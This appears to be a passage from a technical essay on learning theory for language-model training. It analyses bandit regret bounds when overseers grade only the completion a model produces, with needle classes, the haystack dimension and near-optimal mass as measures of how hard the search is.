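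In the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, the reported branching factor is about 12 for base models and about 1.2 for aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and please human raters. On science and engineering questions, with a setting that favours likely tokens, six models had branching factors between 1.23 and 1.35.

At a branching factor of 1.2, there are about 8 × 10^7 plausible completions of 100 tokens, fewer than a billion, so this approach nearly works for short answers from a very predictable model. With T = 10^9, √(KT) is about 0.29 × T, although Exp3's bound, with its constant and logarithm, would still need about ten billion rounds to become informative. But the number of completions passes a billion at 114 tokens and is about 10^79 at 1,000 tokens. With a branching factor of 1.35, it passes a billion at 70 tokens, and with 12, at nine.

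These counts are probably too low. Yang and colleagues advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds, because a limited number of samples misses rare, unpredictable continuations. They also find that unexpected content raises the branching factor. When they told a model mid-task that some event had spoiled its plan, its next step became less predictable. Real-world agents will often learn of such events.

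In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) measured the entropy of whole completions, including the uncertainty about where the model will stop. They drew 100 completions for each of 100 prompts on four tasks, using three families of models. For the instruction-tuned models, the effective number of completions ranged from about 10^7 when Gemma-3-12B wrote code to about 10^387 when it wrote stories. In the other ten combinations of model and task, it was at least 10^17. Instruction tuning reduced the branching factor in every case, but it also made Gemma's stories longer, which raised their effective number by a factor of about 10^87.

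Ignoring implausible texts can also lower reward. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) gives a bound for a learner that considers only a subset of the arms, with regret averaged over a prior distribution of problems. The usual term, of order √(KT log T), shrinks because K is now the size of the subset. But the bound gains a second term, T times the expected gap between the best arm overall and the best arm in the subset. If the best plausible completion is worse than the best possible one by 0.1 on average, the learner may lose 0.1 per round no matter how long it runs. Measuring regret against the best plausible completion removes this term from the bound, but users still receive the worse completions.

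A more drastic version of the idea is to count answers instead of texts. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in every sentence but end in the same number, and an automatic checker looks only at that number. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that their base models produced fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples. They then analysed a bandit problem in which K reasoning traces lead to only m answers and the reward depends only on the answer. They proved that every algorithm still has a worst-case regret of order min{T, K}, so m cannot replace K in the worst-case bound.

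Having few distinct answers does not by itself help a learner that does not know in advance which traces lead to which answers. Suppose that only one trace reaches the correct answer. The learner has to find that trace, however few wrong answers the others share. Because the checker makes no errors, the learner needs to try each trace only once, and the regret stops growing once it finds the right one. But the search takes about K/2 tries on average, which is far more than T when K is far larger than T. Song and colleagues obtain a bound of order √(mT log T), but only by assuming that what the learner finds out about one trace carries over to others with the same answer.

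### Choosing one token at a time

A language model writes a 100-token text by choosing among 50,257 tokens 100 times in a row, rather than choosing once among 10^470 texts. This would make the problem far easier if each token received its own grade, but graders usually judge the whole text.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a combination lock to illustrate the difficulty. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the example back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons. The lock is a chain of states. In each state, a good action leads to the next state and a bad one ends the attempt, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. With two actions per state and 100 steps, a learner acting at random succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts. All its other attempts earn zero, whether they failed at the first step or the last.

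Breaking the choice into steps does not help a learner that relies on reward alone. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the future reward from each action in each state. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* describes a lock where estimates that start at zero all stay at zero until the learner happens to enter the whole correct sequence.

A learner that can see its position in the lock can do better. When an action takes it somewhere new, it can return there and try the next step, so the number of attempts grows only in proportion to the length of the chain. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) uses a lock to compare such a learner with one that, like a language model, has only the starting point and its own earlier actions to go on. A language model can see what it has written so far, but this doesn't show whether it is on the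 right track, because every new opening counts as a new position, whether it is right or wrong.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes the closest match to a text with a single grade at the end. The learner is in either a good or a bad state but cannot see which. It observes the same uninformative signal at every step until the last, when it receives a reward of 1 or 0. With A actions per step and m steps, it needs on the order of A^(m−1) attempts, or about 10^465 for 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. Choosing token by token therefore lowers the exponent only from m to m−1, compared with treating each whole text as an arm.

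Restarting from the middle, as when a model keeps half a draft and rewrites the rest, may not help. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) builds a lock from a series of blocks that all use the same secret sequence of actions. A learner that always starts at the beginning needs a number of attempts exponential in the length of that sequence, and the blocks are arranged so that access to later starting points does not help.

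*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that learning from a single final reward can be far harder than learning from a reward at every step. It describes a problem that existing algorithms can solve to within an error of ε in roughly d²/ε² rounds, where d is the problem's dimension, if they see a reward at each step. The same kind of problem becomes intractable when they see only the final total. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) argues that final rewards are not inherently worse, provided that the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. These findings are compatible, because a learner facing a combination lock has no data on the winning sequence. The lock is therefore an argument about learning from scratch, and it is much weaker if the model already produces good sequences now and then.

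### Grading more samples

Developers often have a model answer the same prompt several times and grade every answer. In a bandit problem, this only raises T. Grading 16 completions in each of a billion rounds gives 16 billion grades, which is more than the number of two-token completions but only about 1/8,000 of the number of three-token completions. Each additional token requires 50,257 times as many grades. Even if we count only plausible text, with a branching factor of 1.2, grading 16 times as many completions makes up for only 15 more tokens.

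The developers might show users only the best of the 16 completions, so that the other 15 don't count towards regret. This hardly changes the search. If only one completion earns a reward, the probability of having found it by round t is still at most 16t/K.

This calculation also assumes that every sample is new, and training makes that less likely. Song and colleagues trained two models on mathematics questions with GRPO, a common method that scores a group of answers to each question and reinforces those above the group's average. They compared the answers produced during training with the same number of samples from the original models. The models in training solved questions faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. Training also reduced the variety of answers to questions the model had not yet solved, where variety was most needed. In batches of eight answers to such questions,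 one GRPO-trained model gave 4.8 distinct answers on average. A penalty for repetition within a batch raised this to 5.4.

### Varying the prompts

Real users send different prompts. In the worst case, this makes the problem harder, even though each prompt is a new opportunity to learn.

Suppose there are S prompts, and knowing the best completion for one doesn't help the learner find the best completion for another. The learner then faces S separate bandit problems, each with K arms and T/S rounds. If T/S is at least K, the regret on each problem is of order √(KT/S), so the total is of order √(SKT). With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and 100 equally common prompts, the lower bound rises from 16 to 158.

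If T/S is less than K, the regret is linear in T, and when no prompt repeats, this happens even for small K. For example, a help desk might have three possible replies, and each customer a new problem that only one reply solves. If nothing connects the problems, the learner can only guess, and it loses 2/3 of the available reward forever.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so prompts are not separate problems. This is presumably why training on one set of questions can improve a model's answers to others. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) shows that this influence can also do damage. The paper treats each mathematics problem as a decision problem with its own unknown reward function, and measures how an update on one problem changes the probability of correct solutions to others. To a first approximation, the change in the logarithm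 of that probability is the product of three quantities: the size of the update, how much better or worse than expected the graded answer was, and how similar the two problem–solution pairs are to the network. In a lookup table with separate entries for each problem, the similarity between different problems would be zero, and the √(SKT) bound would apply in full.

In their experiments, average accuracy rose throughout training, but correct solutions to other problems became less likely. After about 300 steps, the trained model was less likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts. So the prompts in a real deployment are related, and √(SKT) is too pessimistic as a prediction. But an overseer who wants a smaller bound has to specify how the prompts are related, and knowing that they share a network is not enough to do that.

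### Where K hides in the low-stakes target

Christiano's low-stakes target is a total shortfall of O(ρk√T), where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the retraining delay. Each decision may be a whole text, but the number of arms, K, does not appear in the formula because it is part of the constant that the O-notation omits.

For convex losses, the regret bound for gradient descent has the form D × G × √T, where D is the distance from the starting point to the comparator and G bounds the typical size of the gradient estimates. To see how G depends on K, suppose the learner adjusts the probability π(y) of each completion directly, and utilities lie between 0 and ρ. The policy's expected utility in round t is the sum of π(y)U_t(y) over all completions, which is linear in the probabilities, so the convexity condition holds.

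The gradient has K entries, one utility for each completion. If the overseers score only the completion y_t that the model produced, the learner has to estimate all K entries from one number. The standard unbiased estimate, used in Exp3, is U_t(y_t)/π(y_t) for y_t and 0 for every other completion. If a completion has a utility of 1 and a probability of one in a hundred million, the estimate of its entry has a variance of about a hundred million.

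The expected squared length of the estimate is the sum of U_t(y)²/π(y) over all completions y. If the policy is uniform and every utility is close to ρ, this sum is about ρ²K², so G is about ρK. Plain gradient descent then has a bound of order ρK√T, which is worse than the bandit bounds of the previous section. Hedge-style updates reduce the factor of K to √K, apart from a logarithm, because they weight each squared entry by its probability. No method can remove the remaining √K, since the lower bound applies to every algorithm.

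In practice, developers adjust probabilities indirectly, through parameters that produce scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This avoids the enormous estimates. If each completion has its own score, the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen completion has length at most √2, however rare that completion is. But the expected utility is no longer linear, or even concave, in the scores, so the convex regret bound does not apply. Suppose that one completion has utility ρ, all the others have utility 0, and the policy starts out uniform. The slope in the direction of the useful completion is then about ρ/K. For 100-token texts, this is about ρ/10^470, so gradient descent starts on a plateau, and almost every sample gives a gradient estimate of exactly zero.

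Christiano's argument assumes that the overseers can compute U_t exactly, and the regret bound depends heavily on how many outputs they compute it for. If they could score all completions in every round, and there were no retraining delay, Hedge's regret would be at most ρ√(T ln K/2), or about 23ρ√T for 100-token texts. This bound has the same form as the target, with a modest constant.

If the only output scored is the one the model produces, the worst-case regret is almost exactly ρT for any realistic T, because K is so much larger than T. With its constant set to 1, the target ρk√T is smaller than ρT, and therefore informative, exactly when T exceeds k². Whenever the target is informative, then, no algorithm can meet it for every utility function.

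## The condition every learnable problem must meet

If the only graded text is the one the model wrote, no algorithm can keep regret low on every reward function. An overseer who wants an informative bound therefore has to give up at least one premise of the lower bound:

1. Any reward function may occur.
2. The learner sees the reward of the completion it produces and of no other.
3. The comparator is the best completion.
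4. The learner knows nothing in advance about where the good completions lie.

The proof needs all four assumptions. World 2, with its one improved arm, is possible only if any reward function may occur. The algorithm can fail to distinguish it from World 1 only because it receives no reward information about arms it didn't try. A round spent on arm 1 counts as a loss in World 2 only because the algorithm is compared with the improved arm. Because the algorithm has no advance knowledge, the improved arm can be whichever one it tries least.

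The first and last premises overlap, since knowing where good completions lie rules out some reward functions. But a restriction on reward functions is a claim about the grader that someone must state and defend, whereas a base model's probabilities may encode useful knowledge about good completions that nobody can write down. The rest of this section covers the first premise.

### Needle classes

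Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for writing a secret passphrase and 0 for writing anything else. The passphrase is six words from a list of 7,776, so there are about 2.2 × 10^23 candidates, and each candidate defines a different reward function. These functions form a needle class, meaning that each function has one good completion and all the others are equally bad.

With K needles and a passphrase chosen at random, this is the earlier noise-free search for one good arm among K. The learner has found the passphrase by round t with probability at most t/K, and adding up the expected losses gives the same formula as before:

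expected regret ≥ T(1 − (T + 1)/(2K)).

This is an average over passphrases, so the learner's regret is at least this large for at least one of them. In one billion attempts at the six-word passphrase, the learner's expected total reward is about 0.000002.

It is good that this result is true. Passphrases protect accounts because guessing them is hopeless, and an algorithm with an informative regret bound for every reward function could be used to guess them.

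The argument uses only the K needles, so it applies to any class that contains them, whatever other functions the class includes. If a class contains M needles, no algorithm can guarantee regret below T(1 − (T + 1)/(2M)). Guaranteeing even a tenth of the best completion's reward requires M to be at most 5(T + 1). For a billion rounds, that limit is about five billion needles, roughly twice the number of two-token texts in GPT-2's vocabulary and far below the number of three-token texts. An informative bound must therefore exclude classes that contain many more needles than there are rounds.

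The size of the gap between the best text's reward and the rest also matters. If every text earns 0.70 except an unknown one that earns 0.75, a learner that never finds it loses 0.05 per round, and many overseers would accept that. They only need to rule out a hidden text whose reward exceeds the rest by more than the loss they can tolerate.

### The haystack dimension

*Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension* (Amin, Kearns and Syed, 2011) turns this picture into a general measure of difficulty. In its basic setting, the reward function belongs to a known finite class, and the learner observes rewards without noise. The goal is to try the best arm at least once, in as few tries as possible.

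A try can help in two ways. The arm may turn out to be the best one, or its reward may rule out some of the functions that were still possible. For a set F of possible functions, Amin and colleagues therefore give each arm x a score, which is the fraction of F that x is certain to deal with. A function counts if x is its best arm or if it disagrees with the reward that x returned, and the score assumes that x returns the least helpful reward. Then

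θ = min over subsets F of the class of [ max over arms x of the score of x on F ],

and the haystack dimension is 1/θ. It measures how little the best available try achieves on the most stubborn part of the class.

In a needle class, trying an arm and seeing a 0 rules out only one of the K functions, so the haystack dimension is K, the largest value possible. If one arm is best under every function in the class, the dimension is 1, even though it may be very hard to learn the other arms' rewards.

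The bounds cover these two extreme classes and everything between them. A greedy learner that always tries the arm with the highest score removes at least a fraction θ of the remaining functions each time, so it tries the best arm within 1/θ × ln|F| tries, where |F| is the size of the class. Amin and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least 1/(6θ) tries on average for some function in the class. For regret, the lower bound is of order Δ × min{T, 1/θ}, where Δ is the smallest gap between a best arm and a second-best one. So under any algorithm, regret grows linearly for on the order of 1/θ rounds, which is the haystack dimension.

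Amin and colleagues give an example of a class that has one needle per function but is still easy. In each function, one of 2^n candidate arms has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, while n extra arms each have a reward of 0 or 1. The rewards of the extra arms, read in order, give the position of the best candidate in binary. The haystack dimension is between n and 2n, because the learner can try the n extra arms and then choose the best candidate directly. For the six-word passphrase, 78 such clues would be enough. But the learner has to know that the clues exist. Amin and colleagues note that a well-known algorithm for smoothly varying rewards would take exponential time on this class because it doesn't use them.

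Searching for a unique best text is hopeless only when the rewards of the other texts carry no information about which text is best.

The haystack dimension works less well when rewards are noisy, as they are when humans grade. Amin and colleagues describe a class F whose dimension stays constant even though, with noisy rewards, every algorithm has regret of at least order min{1/ε, |F|}, where ε is the small amount by which the clues differ. For infinite classes, their upper and lower bounds use two versions of the dimension, which can have different values. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) describes these results as generally not tight.

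### Near-optimal mass

A different measure is how well a learner could do by drawing texts at random. Hanneke and Yang (2023), in *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable*, start with noiseless pass-or-fail rewards. The learner sees only failures until its first pass, so it could list every attempt up to that point before starting.

That list should be random. Suppose a grader fails at most a billion of the 10^470 completions of 100 tokens, and the learner doesn't know which. The completions on any fixed list of a billion might all fail, but a single completion drawn uniformly at random fails with probability at most 10^−461.

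Each sampling distribution does worst on some reward function, so the learner should choose the distribution whose worst case is best. This distribution guarantees a pass with probability at least γ. Hanneke and Yang prove that succeeding with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − ε)/γ − 1 tries and at most about ln(1/ε)/γ. When γ is 1 per cent, a 90 per cent chance of success takes between 89 and about 230 tries.

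Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, use a version for any rewards between 0 and 1, which they had introduced the year before. For a class of reward functions and an accuracy α, it is

γ(α) = max over distributions p of [ min over reward functions f of P( max f − f(y) ≤ α ) ],

where y is a completion drawn from p and max f is the reward of the best completion. (Strictly, the maxima and minima are suprema and infima.) They call this the generalized maximin volume. The name used here is near-optimal mass, because γ is the largest probability of drawing a near-best arm that one distribution can guarantee for every function in the class.

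The help desk has three possible replies. If exactly one is good and it could be any of them, the best distribution is uniform and γ is 1/3. If exactly two are good but the learner doesn't know which two, γ is 2/3. If reply B is always good, a distribution that always draws B gives γ = 1, no matter how many other replies there are or which of them are good.

Hanneke and Wang's 2025 theorem applies when the reward function is fixed. A class of reward functions is learnable if, for every accuracy α and failure probability δ, some finite number of tries is enough to find an arm within α of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever function in the class is the true one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an arm's rewards may follow any distribution whose mean is the function's value for that arm. Under these conditions, a class is learnable if and only if γ(α) is positive for every α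 above 0.

A positive γ is enough for learning. The learner draws completions from the best distribution p, tries each of them many times to average out the noise, and keeps the one with the highest average. Suppose γ is 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.05. Then 369 draws include a completion within 0.05 of the best with a probability of about 97.5 per cent. By Hoeffding's inequality, trying each of them 8,234 times puts all 369 averages within 0.025 of their true means, again with a probability of 97.5 per cent. The completion the learner keeps is therefore within 0.1 of the best possible one with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This takes about three million tries, regardless of the total number of completions.

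**Why a positive γ is necessary.** Suppose that some algorithm finds a near-best completion with probability at least 1 − δ after T tries, for every reward function in the class. Now suppose we replace the grader's response to each try with a coin flip, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The algorithm still produces an output, and we let p be the distribution of that output, which depends on the algorithm and the coins but not on any reward function.

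Let f be any function in the class, and suppose a grader passes completion y with probability f(y). A fair coin matches the grader's verdict with probability f(y)/2 + (1 − f(y))/2, which is 1/2 whatever f(y) is. All T coins therefore match the grader's verdicts with probability 2^(−T), regardless of what those verdicts are. When they all match, the algorithm receives the same data as in a real run with this grader, so it behaves as it would in that run. A completion drawn from p is therefore near-best with probability at least (1 − δ)2^(−T). The same p works for every f in the class, so γ is at least (1 − δ)2^(−T), which is positive.

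Rearranged, this says that T must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/γ). If γ is zero, no finite number of tries will do.

### Between log(1/γ) and 1/γ

The two halves of the proof also bound how many tries a learner needs. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) summarises these as a lower bound of order log(1/γ) and an upper bound of order 1/γ divided by the square of the accuracy, times some logarithmic factors.

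For text completions of L tokens from a vocabulary of size V, γ can be as small as V^(−L), so the theorem allows anywhere from about L log V to about V^L tries. With 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, that range is roughly 1,560 to 10^470.

Both ends of the range can occur. A needle class on all 100-token texts needs on the order of 10^470 tries. Suppose instead that 1,562 other completions serve as clues, as in the class of Amin and colleagues, with rewards scaled down so that each clue has a mean of 0 or 1/2 and the needle has a reward of 1. Trying each clue 83 times would average out enough of the noise to locate the needle with 95 per cent probability, for a total of about 130,000 tries. Yet γ is about 10^−470 in both classes, because drawing completions at random makes no use of the clues. A tiny γ therefore shows that blind search will fail, but a search that uses clues may still succeed.

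Brukhim and colleagues study how much noise a learner can tolerate in such clues. In their construction, one of K candidates is best, and the mean reward of a single informative arm encodes which one, so γ is 1/K. Without noise, one try of the informative arm identifies the best candidate. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ above a certain threshold, the learner needs K^(2/3) × σ² tries, up to constants and logarithms. When the noise is large, the best strategy is to try the informative arm until only about K^(2/3) candidates are left, then search through those. For K = 10^470 and σ = 1, that means about 10^313 tries. A single try would be enough only if σ were below about 10^−157.

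No human grader is that precise. Even a perfectly consistent grader using a ten-point scale can distinguish only ten cases with each grade, so finding one text among 10^470 takes at least about 470 grades. If text rewards contain useful information, that information has to be spread over many texts, as in the binary example.

With infinitely many candidates, sensitivity to noise becomes extreme. Brukhim and colleagues give a class that takes one try to learn without noise, but that no finite number of tries is enough to learn with any amount of Gaussian noise. Noise-free learning is also hard to characterize, because exact rewards can encode the answer. By adding one arm whose reward encodes which of the others is best, they can turn a hard class into one that takes at most two tries. A measure that certifies hardness from a finite selection of arms and functions therefore cannot determine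 which noise-free classes are learnable, because the selection may omit that arm. Hanneke and Yang construct a class whose noise-free learnability the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. With arbitrary noise, the learner can no longer rely on rewards that encode the answer, and the simple condition on γ exactly determines which classes are learnable.

This qualifies the argument about needles. In a needle class, all the other texts earn the same reward whichever needle is the true one. Even if an overseer finds a group of texts of which only one is good, the problem may be much easier than it looks if some text outside the group earns a reward that depends on which one that is.

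The number of tries also doesn't measure how much computation a learner needs. Brukhim and colleagues describe a class in which the first try returns a coded logical formula. The formula's solution identifies the second arm to try, and that arm's reward identifies the best one. Two tries are enough, but no algorithm can carry out the procedure in polynomial time unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, many problems that computer scientists think intractable would have fast randomised solutions.

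Finding the best arm quickly does not guarantee low regret either. In some of the problems Brukhim and colleagues construct, any algorithm that finds the best arm in the fewest possible tries, d, has regret that grows linearly in d, because the informative arms have low rewards. In a deployment, users would receive those low-reward completions as answers.

### When the reward function changes

The 2025 theorem assumes one reward function for the whole run. A deployed model faces people with different needs, and some may be trying to make it fail. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent picks a new reward function from the class in every round, and the comparator is the single completion with the highest total reward.

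Over T rounds, a fixed completion earns T times its reward under the average of the functions the opponent picked, so competing with the best fixed completion means finding a near-best completion for that average. The average may not belong to the class. Hanneke and Wang (2026) prove that a learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than T if and only if γ is positive at every accuracy for the class's convex hull, the set of all averages of its functions.

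The difference can be large. Suppose the class contains every pass/fail reward function under which exactly half of the K completions pass. If the reward function stays fixed, the learner can write random completions until one passes and then repeat it. It fails once on average, so its expected regret is about 1, however long it runs.

Now suppose that there are two types of customer, who arrive in random order. Each type is satisfied with half of the completions, but only one completion satisfies both types, and the learner doesn't know which. One completion satisfies neither type, and every other completion satisfies exactly one. A needle has appeared in the average function, where the universally acceptable completion earns 1 and almost everything else earns 1/2. By the same counting as for the passphrase, the expected regret is at least

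(T/2) × (1 − (T + 1)/(2K)).

For 100-token texts and a billion rounds, this is about half a billion, compared with about 1 when the reward function is fixed.

Hanneke and Wang's own example has the same structure but infinitely many arms, the points between 0 and 1. Each function gives reward 1 to a set of points of total length 1/2 and 0 to the rest. So γ is 1/2 for the class itself, and the class is easily learnable when the reward function stays the same. But for any distribution p, the opponent can choose a point that p draws with probability zero, then average two functions that both reward that point and disagree everywhere else, so it earns 1 and every other point earns 1/2. For averages, γ is therefore zero at every accuracy below 1/2, which makes the class unlearnable when the reward function changes.

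If γ is positive for the averages and the opponent must fix its whole sequence in advance, a learner can draw (2/γ) ln T completions from the best distribution and run a variant of Exp3 on only those. With γ at 0.01 and a billion rounds, it draws about 4,100 completions. Hanneke and Wang's bound then gives an average regret of at most α plus 0.017, which again does not depend on the total number of completions.

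An adaptive opponent, such as a user who changes tactics in response to the model's answers, can defeat this method by noticing which completions the learner drew and no longer rewarding them. Hanneke and Wang therefore have the learner choose among distributions instead of completions, and draw a fresh completion from the chosen one in every round. They prove that a finite set of distributions is enough whenever γ is positive for the averages. For every average function, at least one distribution in the set gives a near-best completion with probability at least 1 − β. So adaptive opponents do not change which classes are learnable.

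In the current proof, Hanneke and Wang's bound on the number of distributions is exp(8 ln(2/Γ)/(βΓ)), where Γ is the value of γ for averages at the finer accuracy αβ/8. With β = 0.1, this exceeds 10^24 even when Γ is 1. The resulting regret bound is vacuous for any deployment with fewer than about 10^24 rounds. A smaller set of distributions may exist in particular cases, but an overseer would have to find it.

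### Texts of bounded length

When the number of completions K is finite, every class of reward functions is trivially learnable, including the class of all reward functions. The uniform distribution draws the best completion with probability at least 1/K under any reward function, and the same bound holds for averages, so γ is never below 1/K. Hanneke and Wang point out that this recovers the classical finite-armed bandit.

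Without a limit on length, there are infinitely many texts, and a class with a needle for each of them has γ = 0, because no distribution can give every text a probability above some fixed positive level. But the texts can still be put in a numbered list, and for such arms Hanneke and Wang prove that if γ is positive at every accuracy, some finite set of arms contains a near-best one for every function in the class. The proof sorts the texts by their probability under a good distribution p and takes enough of the most probable ones that the rest have a total probability of at most γ/4. For each function, the near-best texts have a total probability of at least γ/2, so at least one of them must be in the finite set. If a class of reward functions on unlimited text is learnable, the learner therefore never needs to write beyond some maximum length.

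For language models, then, "learnable" is a very weak guarantee, and an overseer needs to know how fast the model learns. The passphrase problem is learnable, for example, because a learner given 2.2 × 10^23 attempts would eventually succeed.

How large γ must be depends on how noisy the grades are. With an exact pass/fail grader and a γ of one in a hundred million, the learner has a 90 per cent chance of finding a good completion within about 230 million tries, which is less than a quarter of the rounds in a billion-round deployment. With noisy grades and a γ of one in a thousand, the simple method of drawing a list of completions and averaging each one's grades takes about 37 million tries to get within 0.1 of the best completion. If nothing restricts the reward functions on 100-token texts, the only γ anyone can guarantee is 10^−470. To do better, an overseer needs a reason to believe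 that good completions are common under some known distribution, or that the grades of poor completions help to locate good ones.

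## What can take the place of K

A smaller quantity can replace K if we drop one of the lower bound's premises, but each replacement requires an assumption that some ordinary texts violate.

### Rewards that depend on known features

Suppose a completion's expected reward is a weighted sum of d features. The learner can compute the features of any text but has to learn the weights. A grade for one text then helps the learner estimate the reward of every text that shares its features. *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) proves a regret bound for such linear rewards that does not depend on the number of arms. When that number is exponential in d, the bound matches the minimax lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

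The minimax regret is then of order d√T. To see why, suppose a text can have any combination of the d features, and each one raises or lowers the expected reward by 1/√T. After T noisy grades, an effect of this size is about one standard error, so the learner misjudges a fixed fraction of the features throughout the run. Each misjudged feature adds about 1/√T to the regret per round, so the total over T rounds is of order d√T. With 1,000 features and a constant of 1, the bound becomes informative after a million rounds and guarantees an average regret of 0.01 after ten billion.

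The designer has to supply features that capture what makes a text good. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) notes that a rich set of known features can be hard to obtain. It studies a more flexible model in which every arm has its own weights, as when a shop learns a separate profile for each product. The regret then depends on the number of arms again, but an effective number much smaller than K can replace K.

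Features that are only approximately right may be useless. In a space of 433,000 dimensions, each of the 10^470 texts of 100 tokens can have its own direction, with the inner product of any two between −0.1 and 0.1. If a text's features are its direction and the weights are the direction of one secret text, the weighted sum is 1 for the secret text and within 0.1 of zero for all the others. These features therefore fit every reward function in the needle class to within 0.1. If the fit were exact, the bound of d√T would become informative after about 2 × 10^11 rounds. With an error of 0.1, the true rewards can still be those of a needle class, and finding the secret text takes on the order of 10^470 tries.

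Even a learner that knows the weights has to find the text with the highest weighted sum. *Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses features from a language model's internal representation of the text and chooses one token at a time, always taking the token that looks best. This gives a regret of order L√T, up to logarithms, under two more assumptions. First, adding the same token to two texts of equal length never widens the gap between their utilities. Second, at the point where a text first departs from the best one, the two differ in utility by at most order 1/√T.

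The first assumption rules out combination locks. All unfinished attempts at a lock are worth zero, so the assumption requires any two of them to remain equally valuable after the same tokens are added, even if those tokens complete the correct combination in only one. Together, the assumptions imply that replacing a single token of the best text lowers its value by at most order 1/√T, or about 0.001 when T is a million rounds. Shin and colleagues argue that a single token makes almost no difference. This is true of most tokens, but a reply that tells a patient to take 50 mg instead of 5 mg may differ from the right answer by only one token.

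### Grades for separate positions

If each token received its own reward, and that reward depended only on the token and its position, generating a text of L tokens would amount to L separate bandit problems with V arms each, where V is the vocabulary size. The total regret over T rounds would be of order L√(VT). With GPT-2's vocabulary, a billion rounds and a constant of 1, that is about 0.007 per token per round.

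For example, if a checker reported which words of the six-word passphrase were right, a learner could find it within 7,776 attempts by trying each word on the list in all six positions at once. If the checker reported only how many words were in the right position, the learner could use the same attempts to find which words occur, then a few dozen more to put them in order. The usual checker reports only success or failure, which leaves the learner to search 2.2 × 10^23 candidates.

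*Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (Shibukawa, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where the learner sees only the total. In one example, an advertiser knows how many clicks a set of adverts received, but not which adverts people clicked on. A standard algorithm has a regret bound of order √(KT), where K is the number of possible outputs. For losses that add up over positions, such as the fraction of positions that are wrong, the paper gives a bound of order T^(2/3) that does not explicitly contain K. The algorithm uses the additive structure to turn one total into an estimate for every position. With full information, the corresponding bound is a constant.

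These bounds concern surrogate regret, which compares the learner's loss with a smoother substitute loss achieved by the best linear predictor. They also assume that the outputs can be encoded as compact vectors. In ordinary classification, each label needs its own coordinate, so the vectors have length K and the bounds depend on K again.

Text easily violates the additive assumption. Adding one word to the start of a correct reply shifts every later token, so a grader that compares position by position would mark almost the whole reply wrong. The value of a token also depends on its neighbours. For example, "delete" is fine in "do not delete the backup" but harmful if the model leaves out "not".

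For a single repeated prompt, Shin and colleagues need neither separate grades nor known features, but they keep their assumption about adding the same token to two texts. Their regret bound is of order VL × T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. For texts of 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound becomes informative only after about 10^20 rounds, even with a constant of 1.

### A short list of candidate policies

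An overseer may only want the learner to do as well as the best of N candidate policies. Exp4, another algorithm by Auer and colleagues, keeps a weight for each candidate and draws a completion from their weighted mixture. It then updates the weights using the completion's reward and its probability under each candidate. Exp4's regret against the best candidate is at most of order √(KT ln N).

K remains in the bound because the candidates might propose any completion. But if each candidate gives one fixed reply to each prompt, there are at most N different replies, so N can replace K when it is smaller. For a company choosing between 20 versions of a help-desk assistant over a million rounds, the bound on average regret would be about 0.008, taking the constant as 1. Regret is measured against the best of the 20 versions, so the bound would be the same if all of them were terrible.

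The list of candidate policies can't include everything a neural network could learn. A network with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has up to 2^(16 billion) settings. If each setting were a candidate, ln N would be about 11 billion. With full information, Hedge's bound would become informative after about 5.5 billion rounds. With bandit feedback, the factor of K outside the logarithm remains. If the candidates include, for every text, a policy that always writes that text, then competing with the best of them is the original K-armed problem.

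### One correct completion per prompt

Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, add the assumption that each prompt has exactly one correct answer. The learner hears only whether its answer was right. Their example is a system that sorts images into more than 10,000 categories while a person confirms or rejects each guess. For N candidate policies, they prove that the minimax regret is of order

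min{N + √T, √(KT ln N)},

up to logarithmic factors. If N is small enough, K disappears.

The √T term has no factor of K because only one answer is correct. Only that arm has a reward to estimate, so the noise that put a factor of K into Exp3's bound now adds up to at most 1. The N term is easiest to understand when one candidate is always right. The learner can follow any candidate that has not yet made a mistake, and each error eliminates at least one of them, so it makes at most N − 1 errors. Erez and colleagues prove a similar bound for the harder case where every candidate sometimes errs.

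With 1,000 candidates and a million rounds, N + √T is 2,000, or 0.002 per round, while Exp4's bound, with N in place of K, is about 0.08 per round. But the advantage disappears as the list of candidates grows, because regret of order √(KT) is unavoidable once N exceeds about √(KT), even if the prompts and answers come from a fixed distribution.

*Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) reports that, even when one candidate makes no mistakes, deterministic learners may make up to order K ln K times as many mistakes with bandit feedback as with full information, and that some classes of candidates reach this limit.

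Some text tasks have one correct completion, such as giving a customer's order number in a fixed format, but most have many. If s completions are correct for each prompt, the bound becomes N + √(sT), which is vacuous once s reaches T. The bound gets worse as the help desk accepts more replies, even though having more acceptable replies ought to make the learner's task easier. A bound that improves with s requires a different analysis.

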